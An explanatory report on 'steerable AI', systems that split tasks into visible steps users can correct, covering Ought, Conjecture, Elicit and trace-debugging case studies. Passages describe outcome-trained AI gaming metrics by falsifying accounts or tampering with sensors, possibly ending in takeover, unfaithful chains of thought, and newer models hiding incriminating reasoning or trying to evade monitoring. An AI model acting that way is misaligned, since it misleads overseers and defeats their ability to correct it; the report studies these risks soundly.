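# Steerable AI: systems that work in visible steps which users can correct

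## What is steerable AI?

Steerable AI is a proposal to build AI systems by dividing each task into steps that a person can read, check and change, rather than giving the whole task to one opaque model. Often a different model does each step. A user who disagrees with an assumption or a source can correct it partway through, and the system should then finish the task using the correction. People who favour the approach mostly care about oversight, meaning the ability of a person or another system to notice and correct what an AI does wrong.

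The models in steerable AI systems are nearly always language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by continuing the text piece by piece. An agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop with tools such as web search or a spreadsheet, giving the model each tool's result before its next move. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

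### One question, done two ways

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by the non-profit machine learning lab Ought, uses the example of the question of whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person.

A single language model answers the question in a few paragraphs, which may well be correct. But the person asking cannot tell from them which studies the answer rests on, if any, or whether the people in those studies were similar. If something looks wrong, the person has to ask again and get another complete answer.

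The other way is to follow a procedure. Ought's runs roughly like this:

1. Clarify the question. What kind of iron, in what sort of supplement, for what benefit? What would settle whether to take it?
2. Search for candidate papers, using the question and related terms.
3. Ask the same things of every study. Does it address this question or a close one, in people similar to the user? Is it a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis pooling several trials? Is the risk of bias low enough to accept?
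4. Throw out any study that fails one of those tests.
5. Summarise the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If no study survives, loosen the question and search again.

Ought admits that this process is far from great, and a doctor would probably want it to include a blood test. But a user could step in at any line, for example to narrow the question to a low-dose tablet, set a stricter limit on bias, or put back a study that the screening removed.

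A step is one unit of work whose result a person can read on its own, such as answering "Is this a randomised trial?" for one paper. The trace is the record of all the steps in a run, with their inputs and outputs. Traces get long quickly. Screening 40 candidate papers with three questions each produces 120 answers before the system has summarised anything.

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller subtasks, each with its own input and output. In the iron example, a designer wrote the six lines in advance. A system can also divide a task as it works because, as Ought observes, decomposition is just another subtask. Such a system might add an unplanned subquestion about whether the user is anaemic.

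A trace is easy to confuse with a chain of thought, the reasoning that one model writes before its answer. A chain of thought about iron could read exactly like the six lines above. But in the stepwise system, ordinary program code passes the surviving studies to the summarising step and leaves the rejected ones out. In a chain of thought, one model writes everything, and nothing forces the final answer to depend on the text before it. A chain of thought can misrepresent the reason for a model's answer, according to a 2023 paper by Turpin cited in *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from an AI safety course that year. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what determined the answer.

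### Process and outcome

Ought's essay places machine learning systems on a range from process-based to outcome-based. Builders assemble a process-based system from steps people understand, and judge each step on how well it does its own job. They tune an outcome-based system as a whole for the quality of the final result. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two.

Question-answering systems can be outcome-based, process-based or somewhere in between. An outcome-based system is a single network trained to turn questions into answers. A process-based system uses one model to write search queries, another to pull relevant extracts from the results and a third to shorten long answers, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for that task alone. WebGPT, an early question-answering system from OpenAI, falls between the two. It searches for information, as people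 do, but its training favours whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers, whether or not a person would have typed them.

A system can have separate parts without being process-based. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. It contains three networks, including a "dynamics" network that appears in a diagram of the system to model how the game unfolds. Training adjusts all three networks together to win more reward, so the dynamics network need not represent anything a chess player would recognise as dynamics. A user might not be able to find a mistaken belief about the game in that network and correct it.

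The term "process supervision" is used in two related ways, which causes some confusion. In training, it means checking or rewarding individual steps instead of only the final answer, which a developer can do within a single model. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes it as feedback on each step in a chain of thought. A model trained this way may still give users no way to change anything. Others apply the same contrast to what users do. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, presented in May 2026, defines process-level supervision as a person inspecting and refining a plan's intermediate reasoning, and outcome-level supervision as a person looking only at the final output.

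### Seeing, checking, changing, carrying through

People who describe AI as "transparent" or "controllable" often conflate four things that a system can provide separately. Suppose the person asking about iron is a man in his sixties, and the screening has failed to exclude a trial in pregnant women.

He can see the step if the trace lists that trial among the accepted studies. To check it, he also has to open the entry, notice who took part, and know or suspect that pregnancy changes how much iron a body needs. Users can miss a visible mistake because they never look at it or don't know enough to object.

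To change the step, he needs a control that lets him strike out the trial. The change then has to affect the answer. If that trial was the main evidence that iron helps, the summary should change when it is removed. But the program might leave the old summary in place. Or it might rerun the summary and get the same conclusion, because the summarising model learned a good deal about iron supplements in training and relies on that whichever studies it is given.

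Research tends to distinguish steering from verification. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) defines steering as guiding a system's output from an initial state to a desired one. It defines verification as understanding the output, checking whether it is correct and deciding whether to refine it further. Verification in this sense covers seeing and checking the steps, while steering covers both editing a step and having that edit change the answer. The last two need to be separated because, when the interface accepts an edit that has no effect on the answer, it looks to the user as if the steering worked.

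Before building anything, Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran code. The participants wrote 301 prompts, using 106 to try to steer the method and 57 to help with verification. In 36 prompts, they corrected an assumption the model had made. They could read the code and spot errors in it, but the chat gave them no dependable way to change just one step. Several wanted an undo button and instead typed requests to undo the last step or to ignore the earlier data cleaning and start from scratch. In the group's later experiment with 18 people, participants reported more control with editable steps than with a chat interface, but task success and completion time did not differ, which is a reason not to treat the four things as one.

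A good correction changes whatever depended on the faulty step and leaves the rest of the work alone. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people using a conventional agent were reluctant to send corrections because they feared the agent would redo everything and perhaps break the spreadsheet. The paper's system, PISTA, lets a user edit one step without rerunning the whole task.

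A steerable system also has to select which steps to offer users. A coding agent may take hundreds of small actions to fix one bug, and most of them don't interest anyone. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) therefore defines steerability in terms of decision points, which are moments where there are real alternatives or commitments and a person's choice can shape what happens afterwards. By this definition, an agent that stops for approval before opening every file is not very steerable, because the important choices are hard to notice among the trivial ones. The paper finds that current coding agents support steerability only weakly.

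"Steering" has another meaning in AI research. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations to make some behaviour stronger or weaker. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, includes one that scales a steering vector to turn the intensity of a model's reasoning up or down. This kind of steering requires access to the model's internals and adjusts a general tendency. In this report, steering means that a user corrects a system's visible steps. For example, the man with the iron question asks in words for one study to be removed from a list.

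### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of the idea is factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 assistants as capable and motivated as you are. They also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that you get their answers at once. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the two layers provide about 2,500 hours of thought, in stretches of no more than 15 minutes. The open question is which problems would still be out of reach. Ought gave the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato most of the credit for the later argument about process and outcome. It applied its ideas in Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, which by Ought's count had about 1,500 monthly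 users in early 2022. Elicit says its design favours bounded, transparent components over large black-box models. In February 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed something similar from a different starting point. Its *Cognitive Emulation* called for systems built from simpler parts that reason in human-like ways and stay within human-like limits, and it named Ought among those with similar ideas. The proposals for teams of specialised models came later and had commercial motives as well as safety ones. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argued for "expert orchestration", in which a router sends each request, or each part of one, to a suitable model, and separate judge models score the candidates on qualities such as factual accuracy. Most of them worked at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

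### The position in late 2026

In 2022 Ought thought it was undecided whether the most powerful systems would be process-based or outcome-based. So far, the most powerful ones have been outcome-based. They are general models, in which the same network writes code, fills in spreadsheets and reviews papers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, credits pre-training (the initial learning from text), reinforcement learning and alignment work. Reinforcement learning falls at the outcome end of Ought's range, at least when it grades the finished result.

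These general models have nonetheless adopted some features of steerable systems. Many show users a plan or some of their reasoning as they work. According to OpenAI, Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and it waits for a reply before consequential decisions. Users can also send it "steering messages" during a task. Earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost the original request, another case of a correction changing more than the user intended. OpenAI reports that Astra adds the new requirement and keeps the old ones.

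How much users can correct this way depends on how much of the work appears as text, and that share may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The company's launch announcement adds that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. In September 2026, Fast Company Middle East relayed reports that the model does more of its computation in an internal state that never becomes words, which users cannot read or edit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written thinking, and counts this as weak evidence that the model may be harder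 to monitor. Harder problems still seem to require more visible work. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model struggled to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need.

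## Why might many visible steps be safer than one opaque model?

Ought argued that AI built out of steps people understand could do useful work on questions where nobody learns the right answer in time to train on it. Such systems would also have less opportunity to score well on their builders' chosen measure without doing the intended work. Conjecture worried that nobody can predict what a large opaque model will be able to do.

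### Questions without results

A developer can collect outcome data throughout the day for a model that predicts the next 30 minutes, but has to wait 30 years for data on predictions 30 years ahead. Ought gives the long-term effects of vaccines as an example, and thinks outcome data is nearly as hard to get for policy, institutional planning and AI safety research. The data is plentiful for holding people's attention with videos, persuading them in short conversations and developing toxic molecules. Ought wanted AI to help people plan and work out what is true at least as much as it helps them persuade each other.

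People sometimes trust a process they can't test directly because they understand how it works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the magnetism of iron-bearing minerals in the surrounding sediment, although they can never check the result against a known date. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI for the same reason. A designer would divide a long task into short ones that a person can demonstrate or grade today, and train models on those.

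The rest of the argument depends on whether long tasks can be divided like that, which is an empirical question. One commenter on Ought's essay worried that nobody has laid out the right processes for models to follow, and that a fixed process might limit a model's creativity. Letting the system divide the task itself avoids a fixed process, but then someone has to judge whether it divided the task well.

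Developers can't train a model on 30-year results they don't have, but a model trained on other results could still forecast well, since skills can carry over from short tasks to long ones. Users would have little to judge such a forecast by except the model's record on other tasks, so they might reasonably want to read the model's reasons.

### Gaming the measure

Suppose a company wants an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. It could train a network on business returns to pick whatever looks good in hindsight. Ought would instead train the adviser to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining those decisions. As a compromise, an opaque predictor of long-term results could choose among options the supervisor already finds acceptable.

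Training on returns is risky because they only stand in for what the company's owners want. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. A weak adviser may be able to raise returns only by giving good advice, but a much more capable one might find it easier to falsify the accounts. Ought expected that systems trained for high scores would eventually corrupt institutions or tamper with sensors once that became the easier way to score well. It thought that, at the extreme, this could end in an AI takeover. In 2022 Ought also said that AI was not yet good at gaming people's metrics, so this part of its argument was a forecast. Researchers can now test that forecast by looking at what models learn when they are graded only on their results.

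When a supervisor judges decisions in advance, their approval is still a score, and a model could learn to write plans that look good but aren't. Ought's best reply is that small steps leave less room for this. It is harder to make a bad answer look good when the question is "Is this a randomised trial?" than when the task is to write a five-year hiring plan. That reply works only if people judge the pieces more accurately than the whole. Experiments can also measure this, but Ought offered no measurements.

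### Smaller parts and less hidden work

Ought titled this part of its case "safety by construction", but claimed only that people might be able to avoid the gaming if they understood the role of every component and had good arguments that each would fill its role. Another system could build and understand some of the components, as long as people understood that system.

Visible steps also leave less of the work hidden. Safety researchers worry about inner alignment failures, in which a model pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. Ought thinks these are most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge from people, as if it had developed a new branch of science that they couldn't follow. A small model that reads one abstract and returns yes or no has little opportunity to do that. Ought saw this approach as a complement to interpretability research, which studies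 what happens inside a network. The better people are at dividing tasks into steps, the less they depend on that research succeeding.

One objection is that the parts of a stepwise system are opaque models too. Ought conceded this, saying that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent because training sets each layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. It claimed only an improvement on the margin.

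That reply was stronger when the parts were small. If a large general model does every step, each step can contain as much hidden computation as the single model would have used for the whole task. The program still controls what passes between the steps, so it can have a model screen a paper for bias without giving it the answer the user hopes for. This limits what a part can do, but less than restricting its computation would.

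### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture worried more about capability than about gaming. Developers make models more powerful by training them on more data with more computing power, and learn afterwards what the models can do. People were still discovering abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. A developer working this way can't tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. Ordinary laws and institutions also assume human limits that an AI system might not have.

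Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to keep systems within human-like limits that their builders could predict. For instance, a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. The company used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers must label code "unsafe" if it escapes the usual memory checks.

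Conjecture wanted to emulate reasoning rather than brains. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a piece of reasoning, as long as it behaved as that reasoning should and nothing unaccounted for happened underneath. As a test, Conjecture suggested that someone should be able to substitute these systems for people in any arrangement that relies on them without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

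Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published that July, named four things the company would avoid:

- scaling models up without a cap
- autonomous agents, or swarms of them
- big black boxes
- using unsupervised training to produce a complete decision-making system from end to end

Conjecture proposed building libraries of human-level routines on top of efficient, special-purpose models, in workflows that users could read and edit. It accepted that the result would be less powerful than a superintelligence, and said this was intentional. If the design worked, the main remaining danger would be people misusing AI, rather than AI pursuing the wrong goals.

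Many commenters on Conjecture's proposal asked how it would work. The company had withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build general AI, and one reader said that what it did publish sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda. Another, who had once considered a similar project, now expected human-level general AI within five years and doubted there was time for one.

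A deeper problem is that if human thinking is largely opaque, a faithful copy of it will be opaque too. A chess player rated around 1400 raised this objection. They looked a few moves ahead but chose mostly by an intuition they could not explain, and AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, seemed to them to play the same way. Conjecture itself, in its footnotes, counts much of human intuition as Magic. A legible system would have to follow the reasons people give when they explain themselves, which may not be how they do their best work. The ability lost by keeping to reasons that people can state would also need to be measured.

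Limiting each part may also fail to limit the whole. One commenter pointed out that a single human-level system running at human speed gives an employer about as much as hiring a person would, but a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system. The commenter saw no plan for making that larger system safe.

### Readable parts, unreadable wholes

By the end of 2024, Conjecture was presenting the idea as a branch of software engineering. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, its co-founders Leahy and Alfour (2024) used the term "cognitive software" for instructions that one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but could not yet turn into ordinary code. They wanted engineers to write, test and maintain these instructions like any other program. Developers can evaluate a neural network as a whole, but they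 can't test each piece separately, and fixing one failure often causes another elsewhere.

The roadmap also argues that readable parts make it easier to hold people responsible. If a social network's recommendation system were handwritten code and someone added a line making members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular, a court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it. If a trained network had the same effect, the company could blame the algorithm. This is a reason to prefer readable parts even if AI never learns to game anything.

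Leahy and Alfour retell a story, from a user of the forum Hacker News, about the code behind Oracle's database. The code has millions of lines and depends on thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. After changing one line, programmers run tests that take days. Leahy and Alfour think neural networks are worse, because there is no code to read. But the story also weakens their case for visible steps, because programmers can read any line of that database and, by this account, none of them knows how it all works.

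Leahy and Alfour knew of the problem from Voyager, a research system that plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs, which later programs can reuse. A person can read every one of these programs. The early ones had sensible names and jobs, such as crafting a chest or mining coal. Later the collection acquired "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js" and a program for catching exactly five fish safely. Leahy and Alfour proposed remedies from software engineering, including better debugging tools, measures of complexity and human review. The third of their five phases had to establish whether these would keep a large collection understandable.

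A commenter on Ought's essay had made the general objection two years earlier. The commenter thought they could predict the failures of a system they knew was optimised for a particular outcome in a particular environment better than those of an equally capable program with several thousand handwritten lines. It is probably also easier to search automatically for inputs that break a trained system. If so, people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome well. Another commenter warned that a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave in conditions unlike its training. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that the case for visible steps is strongest in new conditions, which most long-range policy questions involve.

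Conjecture got only as far as tools for the early phases of its roadmap, in which full cognitive emulation was the fifth phase. The roadmap announced Tactics, a platform for running short programs that call language models, and CTAC, a language for writing those programs, which Leahy and Alfour described as an early proof of concept. They also wanted to train an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts, so that engineers could add facts one at a time and check how the model interpreted each one, but this was too expensive. In August 2025 Conjecture was still advertising for partners for Tactics, "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation", and offering custom systems to businesses. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing, and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Companies close for many reasons,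 so the closure is weak evidence about the design. But tools for the early phases can't show whether the limits on a complete system would have held.

### Two attractors

Even if visible steps are safer, developers might not keep them. Ought described both kinds of system as attractors, meaning that each is hard to leave once adopted, but thought the pull towards outcome-based systems was stronger.

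Suppose the iron assistant has one model that extracts passages from studies and another that writes the summary. The developer starts training both together on users' ratings of the final answer, and the ratings go up. But the first model is now learning to pass on whatever text leads the second to write a highly rated answer, even if another passage is more relevant. A user who opens that step still sees the text labelled as a relevant extract. Ought claims that a developer can almost always improve any single metric by training the parts together like this, and that soon nobody can interpret the parts separately. Researchers can check the second half of that claim by testing whether each part still does its own job after joint training.

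Ought thought a process-based system might protect itself. One component would propose actions and give reasons for them, and another would check the proposals for mistakes. If the first proposed changing some of the system's weights just because overall scores would rise, the second would reject the change, because every component must keep a role that makes sense without reference to the overall objective.

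Ought admitted that this attractor looks a lot narrower. The mechanism protects only the system that contains it, so it has no effect on a rival company's systems. It also needs a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and components that don't. One of Ought's own examples shows how hard that line is to draw. A search engine evaluates each result on separate questions, such as whether its author is an expert, and then uses a tiny network, fitted to users' scores, to weight the answers. Ought was willing to accept small amounts of outcome-based training, but a developer could make a dozen such adjustments that each look harmless.

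A commenter on Ought's essay asked why anyone would install the rule, given how strongly the people running a system would want better results. The commenter thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on cost. For example, the builder of a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or could combine general vision and movement networks and share the cost of training them with other builders. The argument assumes that training costs more than running the finished system. Sharing has since become normal, but much of what developers share is a single general model rather than a set of parts with separate jobs. The commenter had partly anticipated this, and wondered whether a shared model that someone then fine-tunes (trains a little further for one purpose) should count as process-based or outcome-based.

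### The record of end-to-end learning

In vision and language, end-to-end networks trained on outcomes replaced early systems made of separate parts that their designers understood. Ought called this "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning" and acknowledged that nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks. Conjecture similarly conceded that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, took a great deal of specialised human work, while AlphaZero is simpler and far stronger. It expected cognitive emulation, its own path to general AI, to be slower for the same reason. One commenter thought cognitive emulation looked much like the AI that people had tried and failed to build before deep learning.

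Ought's partial answer to the historical objection was that some of the gap between outcome-based and process-based systems might have come from where the effort went. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and Ought thought their researchers preferred outcome-based training even where it worked worse. The success of outcome-trained general models since 2022 fits the objection, but most of the effort has still gone into training on outcomes, so this success doesn't show how much is due to the method and how much to the effort.

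A better answer is that end-to-end learning's record comes from benchmarks, which need tasks with known answers. Ought's argument was mainly about tasks without them. It would still lose much of its practical force if general models proved clearly better at those tasks too, and only a comparison on the same tasks can settle how much performance is lost by working in visible steps. How much performance is worth giving up for safety is a question of values. Conjecture was willing to give up a lot, while Ought hoped for systems good enough that nobody would have to.

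Neither had a technical way to make competitors follow the constraint. Ought expected problems with early advanced AI to make the case for process obvious. It thought people would then probably switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, if someone had already worked out how to build them. It also thought that norms and laws might help. Elicit hopes to use the market as well, by showing users that they can demand transparency and control, and showing companies how to provide them. When a reader of the roadmap objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, Leahy replied that this was a governance problem and that choosing illegible systems was a political choice. The reader thought it was a bad idea to rely on governance here, because the boundary between legible and illegible systems is fuzzy and the incentive to cross it is huge. A law would have to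 define when a component still has a clear role of its own, and it isn't obvious how an inspector should classify a search engine with a tiny trained network in the middle.

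## How does a program of small model calls work, and how are its mistakes found?

Ought tested its argument on a narrow task, answering questions about scientific papers for users of Elicit. People who review medical evidence want to know whether a trial compared the treatment with a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. Bias is less likely when participants can't tell which treatment they are getting. A trial report can have dozens of paragraphs, and only one or two may contain the answer.

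### A two-step program

A compositional program is ordinary code that calls a model many times and gives each call only the input it needs. Elicit's method for questions about papers was roughly this:

```
question = "What placebo did the trial use?"

for each paragraph in the paper:
    score[paragraph] = RANKER(question, paragraph)

best = the paragraph with the highest score

answer = MODEL("Answer the question from this excerpt.
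                If the excerpt doesn't mention the answer, say so.",
               question, best)
```

For a paper with 60 paragraphs, this program makes 61 calls. In each of the first 60, a small ranking model reads one paragraph and returns a score. In the last, a language model reads the top-ranked paragraph and writes the answer. It has no access to the other 59, so a better language model won't help if the ranker picks the wrong paragraph.

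*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis. The ranker chose a paragraph about the trial's 46 secondary outcomes, which mentions a placebo group but not what the group received. Another paragraph explains that these patients got the same sugar solution without the vitamin. Someone who sees only the program's failed answer can't tell whether the model misread this description or never received it, but a glance at the trace shows which happened. Identifying the step where an error occurred, rather than just noticing that something is wrong, is called localisation.

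Reppert and colleagues point out that because the code controls the inputs to each call, it can also guarantee that a piece of written reasoning contributed to the answer, provided the answering call has nothing else it could use to solve the task.

### Finding the weak step

Iterated decomposition is a loop for improving such programs. A developer goes through five steps:

1. Write a minimal program that divides the task into pieces a model can do.
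2. Run it on examples with known correct answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
4. Open the traces of the failures and find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step, for instance by dividing it further, rewording its prompt or adding worked examples.

The developer then goes back to the second step, and stops when the program is good enough or the time and money run out.

The fourth step is the laborious one, because a single run can involve thousands of calls. Reppert and colleagues built an open-source viewer for it, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the inputs and outputs of the program's functions. A tree shows the calls in the order they ran, and the developer can expand it to see which call led to which. A table lets the developer sort and filter the calls, for example to compare every score the ranker gave. A third view shows the details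 of one call, including its source code and the exact prompt, with colours marking the text that the program inserted. A developer might start from a wrong answer in the tree, filter the table to show all the ranking calls, and open the one for the paragraph that should have ranked first.

### Three case studies

Ought applied the loop to placebos, to the flow of participants through trials, and to papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Each study started from the two-step program above. The scores come from papers that the developers held back for testing.

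| Task | Answers scored | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the trials in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about NLP papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

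The starting program wrongly reported no placebo for 14 of the 48 trials. In all 14, the ranker had missed the passage that stated most clearly that there was a placebo, and in 10 it had found no evidence of one. The developers wrote a new program that checked for a placebo in two ways. The first was to list the groups in the trial, describe each one and check whether any looked like a placebo group. The second was to check every paragraph separately for a placebo and combine the answers. To describe the placebo, the program compared paragraphs in pairs and used several of the best, since the details are often scattered through a paper.

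The traces then showed that the first route contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, a follow-up step flagged that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and the route returned "unclear". Nearly all of the improvement came from applying the question to every paragraph. The first route copied the developers' own reasoning, and nobody reading the code would have guessed that it helped so little. A crude list of keyword rules that looked for words like "open-label" and then for "placebo" also got 94% on the yes-or-no question, but only 10% on the descriptions.

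Adherence, meaning whether participants kept to the treatment, was harder. Of the starting program's 64 errors, 51 were false reports that the paper didn't mention adherence, all caused by the ranker. To see how much a better ranker could help, the developers gave the language model the correct passages by hand. Accuracy rose to only 77%, so the answering step also needed work.

Instead of using the ranker, they measured how likely the language model was to reply that each paragraph didn't mention the answer, and kept the paragraphs where that reply was unlikely. This raised the share of relevant paragraphs kept from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence reached 61%. Adding an expert's worked examples, which showed how much detail to include, raised accuracy to 70%.

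Other sensible ideas didn't work. For example, adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs and dropped the unnecessary ones lowered adherence accuracy from 61% to 54%. The improvements reduced false reports that a paper didn't mention adherence from 51 to 18, but answers that described adherence when the paper gave no information rose from 6 to 12.

For the NLP papers, the developers reused the adherence program with new worked examples. The variants they tried ranked in the same order as before, which is some evidence that the improvements weren't specific to medicine.

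Several of these samples are small. Correct descriptions of placebos, for example, rose from 5 out of 20 to 13. The 135 adherence answers also come in clusters from the same papers, so they provide less information than 135 independent cases would, as Reppert and colleagues acknowledge.

### The developer had the answers

In these studies, the person supervising the steps was always the developer, who had the correct answer. For the medical tasks, two paid workers had each written a reference answer, and someone at Ought had settled the final version, often after substantial changes. The developer therefore opened a trace already knowing that the program had failed and what it should have found, while a user of Elicit knows neither. The studies are good evidence that traces help an expert repair a program, but they did not test whether a user would notice a mistake.

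They also leave a gap in Ought's wider argument, which was about questions whose answers nobody learns in time. A developer could tune a program on old trials and then use it on questions without known answers, but someone would have to show that the tuning carries over to those questions.

The headline gains also don't measure the benefit of splitting the task into steps, since the starting programs already had two. Only the placebo study included a comparison with a single prompt, in which the developers put as much of the paper as would fit and told the model to think step by step. The model scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on describing it, well below the final program. But the model was text-davinci-002, released by OpenAI in 2022, which had room for only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, including its answer, so it couldn't have read a long paper in full. Reppert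 and colleagues say their programs helped mostly by making better use of long documents.

Later models need that help much less. In 2025, *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* tested general models on a related job, checking whether trial reports contain the items that reporting standards require. Without worked examples, the best model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding the items and penalises false alarms. Every model beat the previous best system by at least 40 percentage points. Reppert and colleagues had already written that process supervision was ahead only because models were still weak, and that without better tools it would eventually fall behind on performance. They hoped that models would learn to run the whole loop of diagnosis and repair themselves, with people still able in principle to understand the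 result.

### The compositionality gap

Another, longer-lasting reason for separate calls is that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. For example, it may correctly name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, yet get the answer wrong when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. Ofir Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022. They measured it by how often a model gets the whole question wrong when it answers every subquestion correctly, which was around 40% of the time for the GPT-3 family of models.

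The gap persists in newer models, though its size depends heavily on the test. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed it in Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek and GPT models on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of the time after getting both subquestions right. The 40% and 18% figures come from different questions and models, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

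Results are much worse for models that researchers trained themselves so that they could control which facts the models had seen. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), the linking person was always one of 100,000 individuals. For one group of these people, models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but rarely managed to combine two. This may be partly due to how information moves through the network. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often works out the intermediate answer, such as the friend's name, but that later layers of the network fail to use it.

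A program avoids the problem by asking for the friend's name and then inserting it into a second question. But a single model can do something similar by writing down the name before it continues. Press and colleagues found that a chain of thought narrowed the gap, and that having the model ask and answer explicit follow-up questions narrowed it further. The gap is therefore a good reason to write down intermediate answers, but a weaker reason to put each one in a separate call.

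### How errors compound

Dividing a task also adds chances to fail. If a program has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, all the steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. If each of ten steps is 95% reliable, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For all ten to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be about 99% reliable.

Checking can recover some of this lost reliability. If a checker repairs half of the errors at each step, the steps become 97.5% reliable and the whole run succeeds about 78% of the time. But this assumes the checker never damages a correct step. If it damages 2% of correct steps, each step is 95.6% reliable and the success rate falls to about 64%.

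Independence means that a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. Real programs routinely violate this assumption. If the ranker sends the wrong paragraph to the answering step, that step will almost certainly fail too. Ought's starting program failed to describe the placebo in 15 trials that had one, and in 14 of those it had already wrongly judged that there was no placebo.

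If failures cluster like this, the 60% may be too low. If each of the ten steps fails in 5% of runs, but always in the same runs, the other 95% contain no errors. The 60% is also an estimate of how often every step is right, and the final answer may not need that. When a program applies the same question to 50 paragraphs, one missed mention may do no harm because another paragraph contains the same information.

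The figure for the checker is more likely to be too optimistic. A checker that sees only the wrong paragraph will confirm that it doesn't mention the answer. If the checker is the same model as the worker, it may also misread the same sentence in the same way. The checker will tend to repair errors that are easy to see, so a developer has to measure how often the whole program succeeds and can't rely on multiplying the figures for each step.

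### Elicit in 2026

Elicit's systematic review tool is a similar but much bigger program. A systematic review tries to find and combine every study on a question, and doctors and policymakers rely on these reviews to write guidelines. Elicit divides the job into gathering papers, screening them, extracting data and writing a report. A setup page shows all the stages before anything runs, and users can go back and change the settings partway through.

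Elicit begins with up to 1,000 papers, and users can add or remove searches or upload their own papers. It then suggests screening criteria, which users can edit, switch off or add to. For each paper, they can see the decision on every criterion, with a supporting quotation, and overrule the result. A slider makes the screening as a whole stricter or looser. For extraction, users choose the columns of a table, try them on a few papers first, and can click on any cell in the finished table to see the supporting passage.

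By default, the final report uses only the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, even if more passed. Subscribers can raise this limit to 135 or 200, depending on their plan. A user who puts a low-scoring study back into a large review should therefore check that the report includes it.

In 2026 Elicit also introduced a research agent for less standardised work. Users can watch its reasoning and methods as it works, and can check each claim using the citations Elicit attaches to individual sentences.

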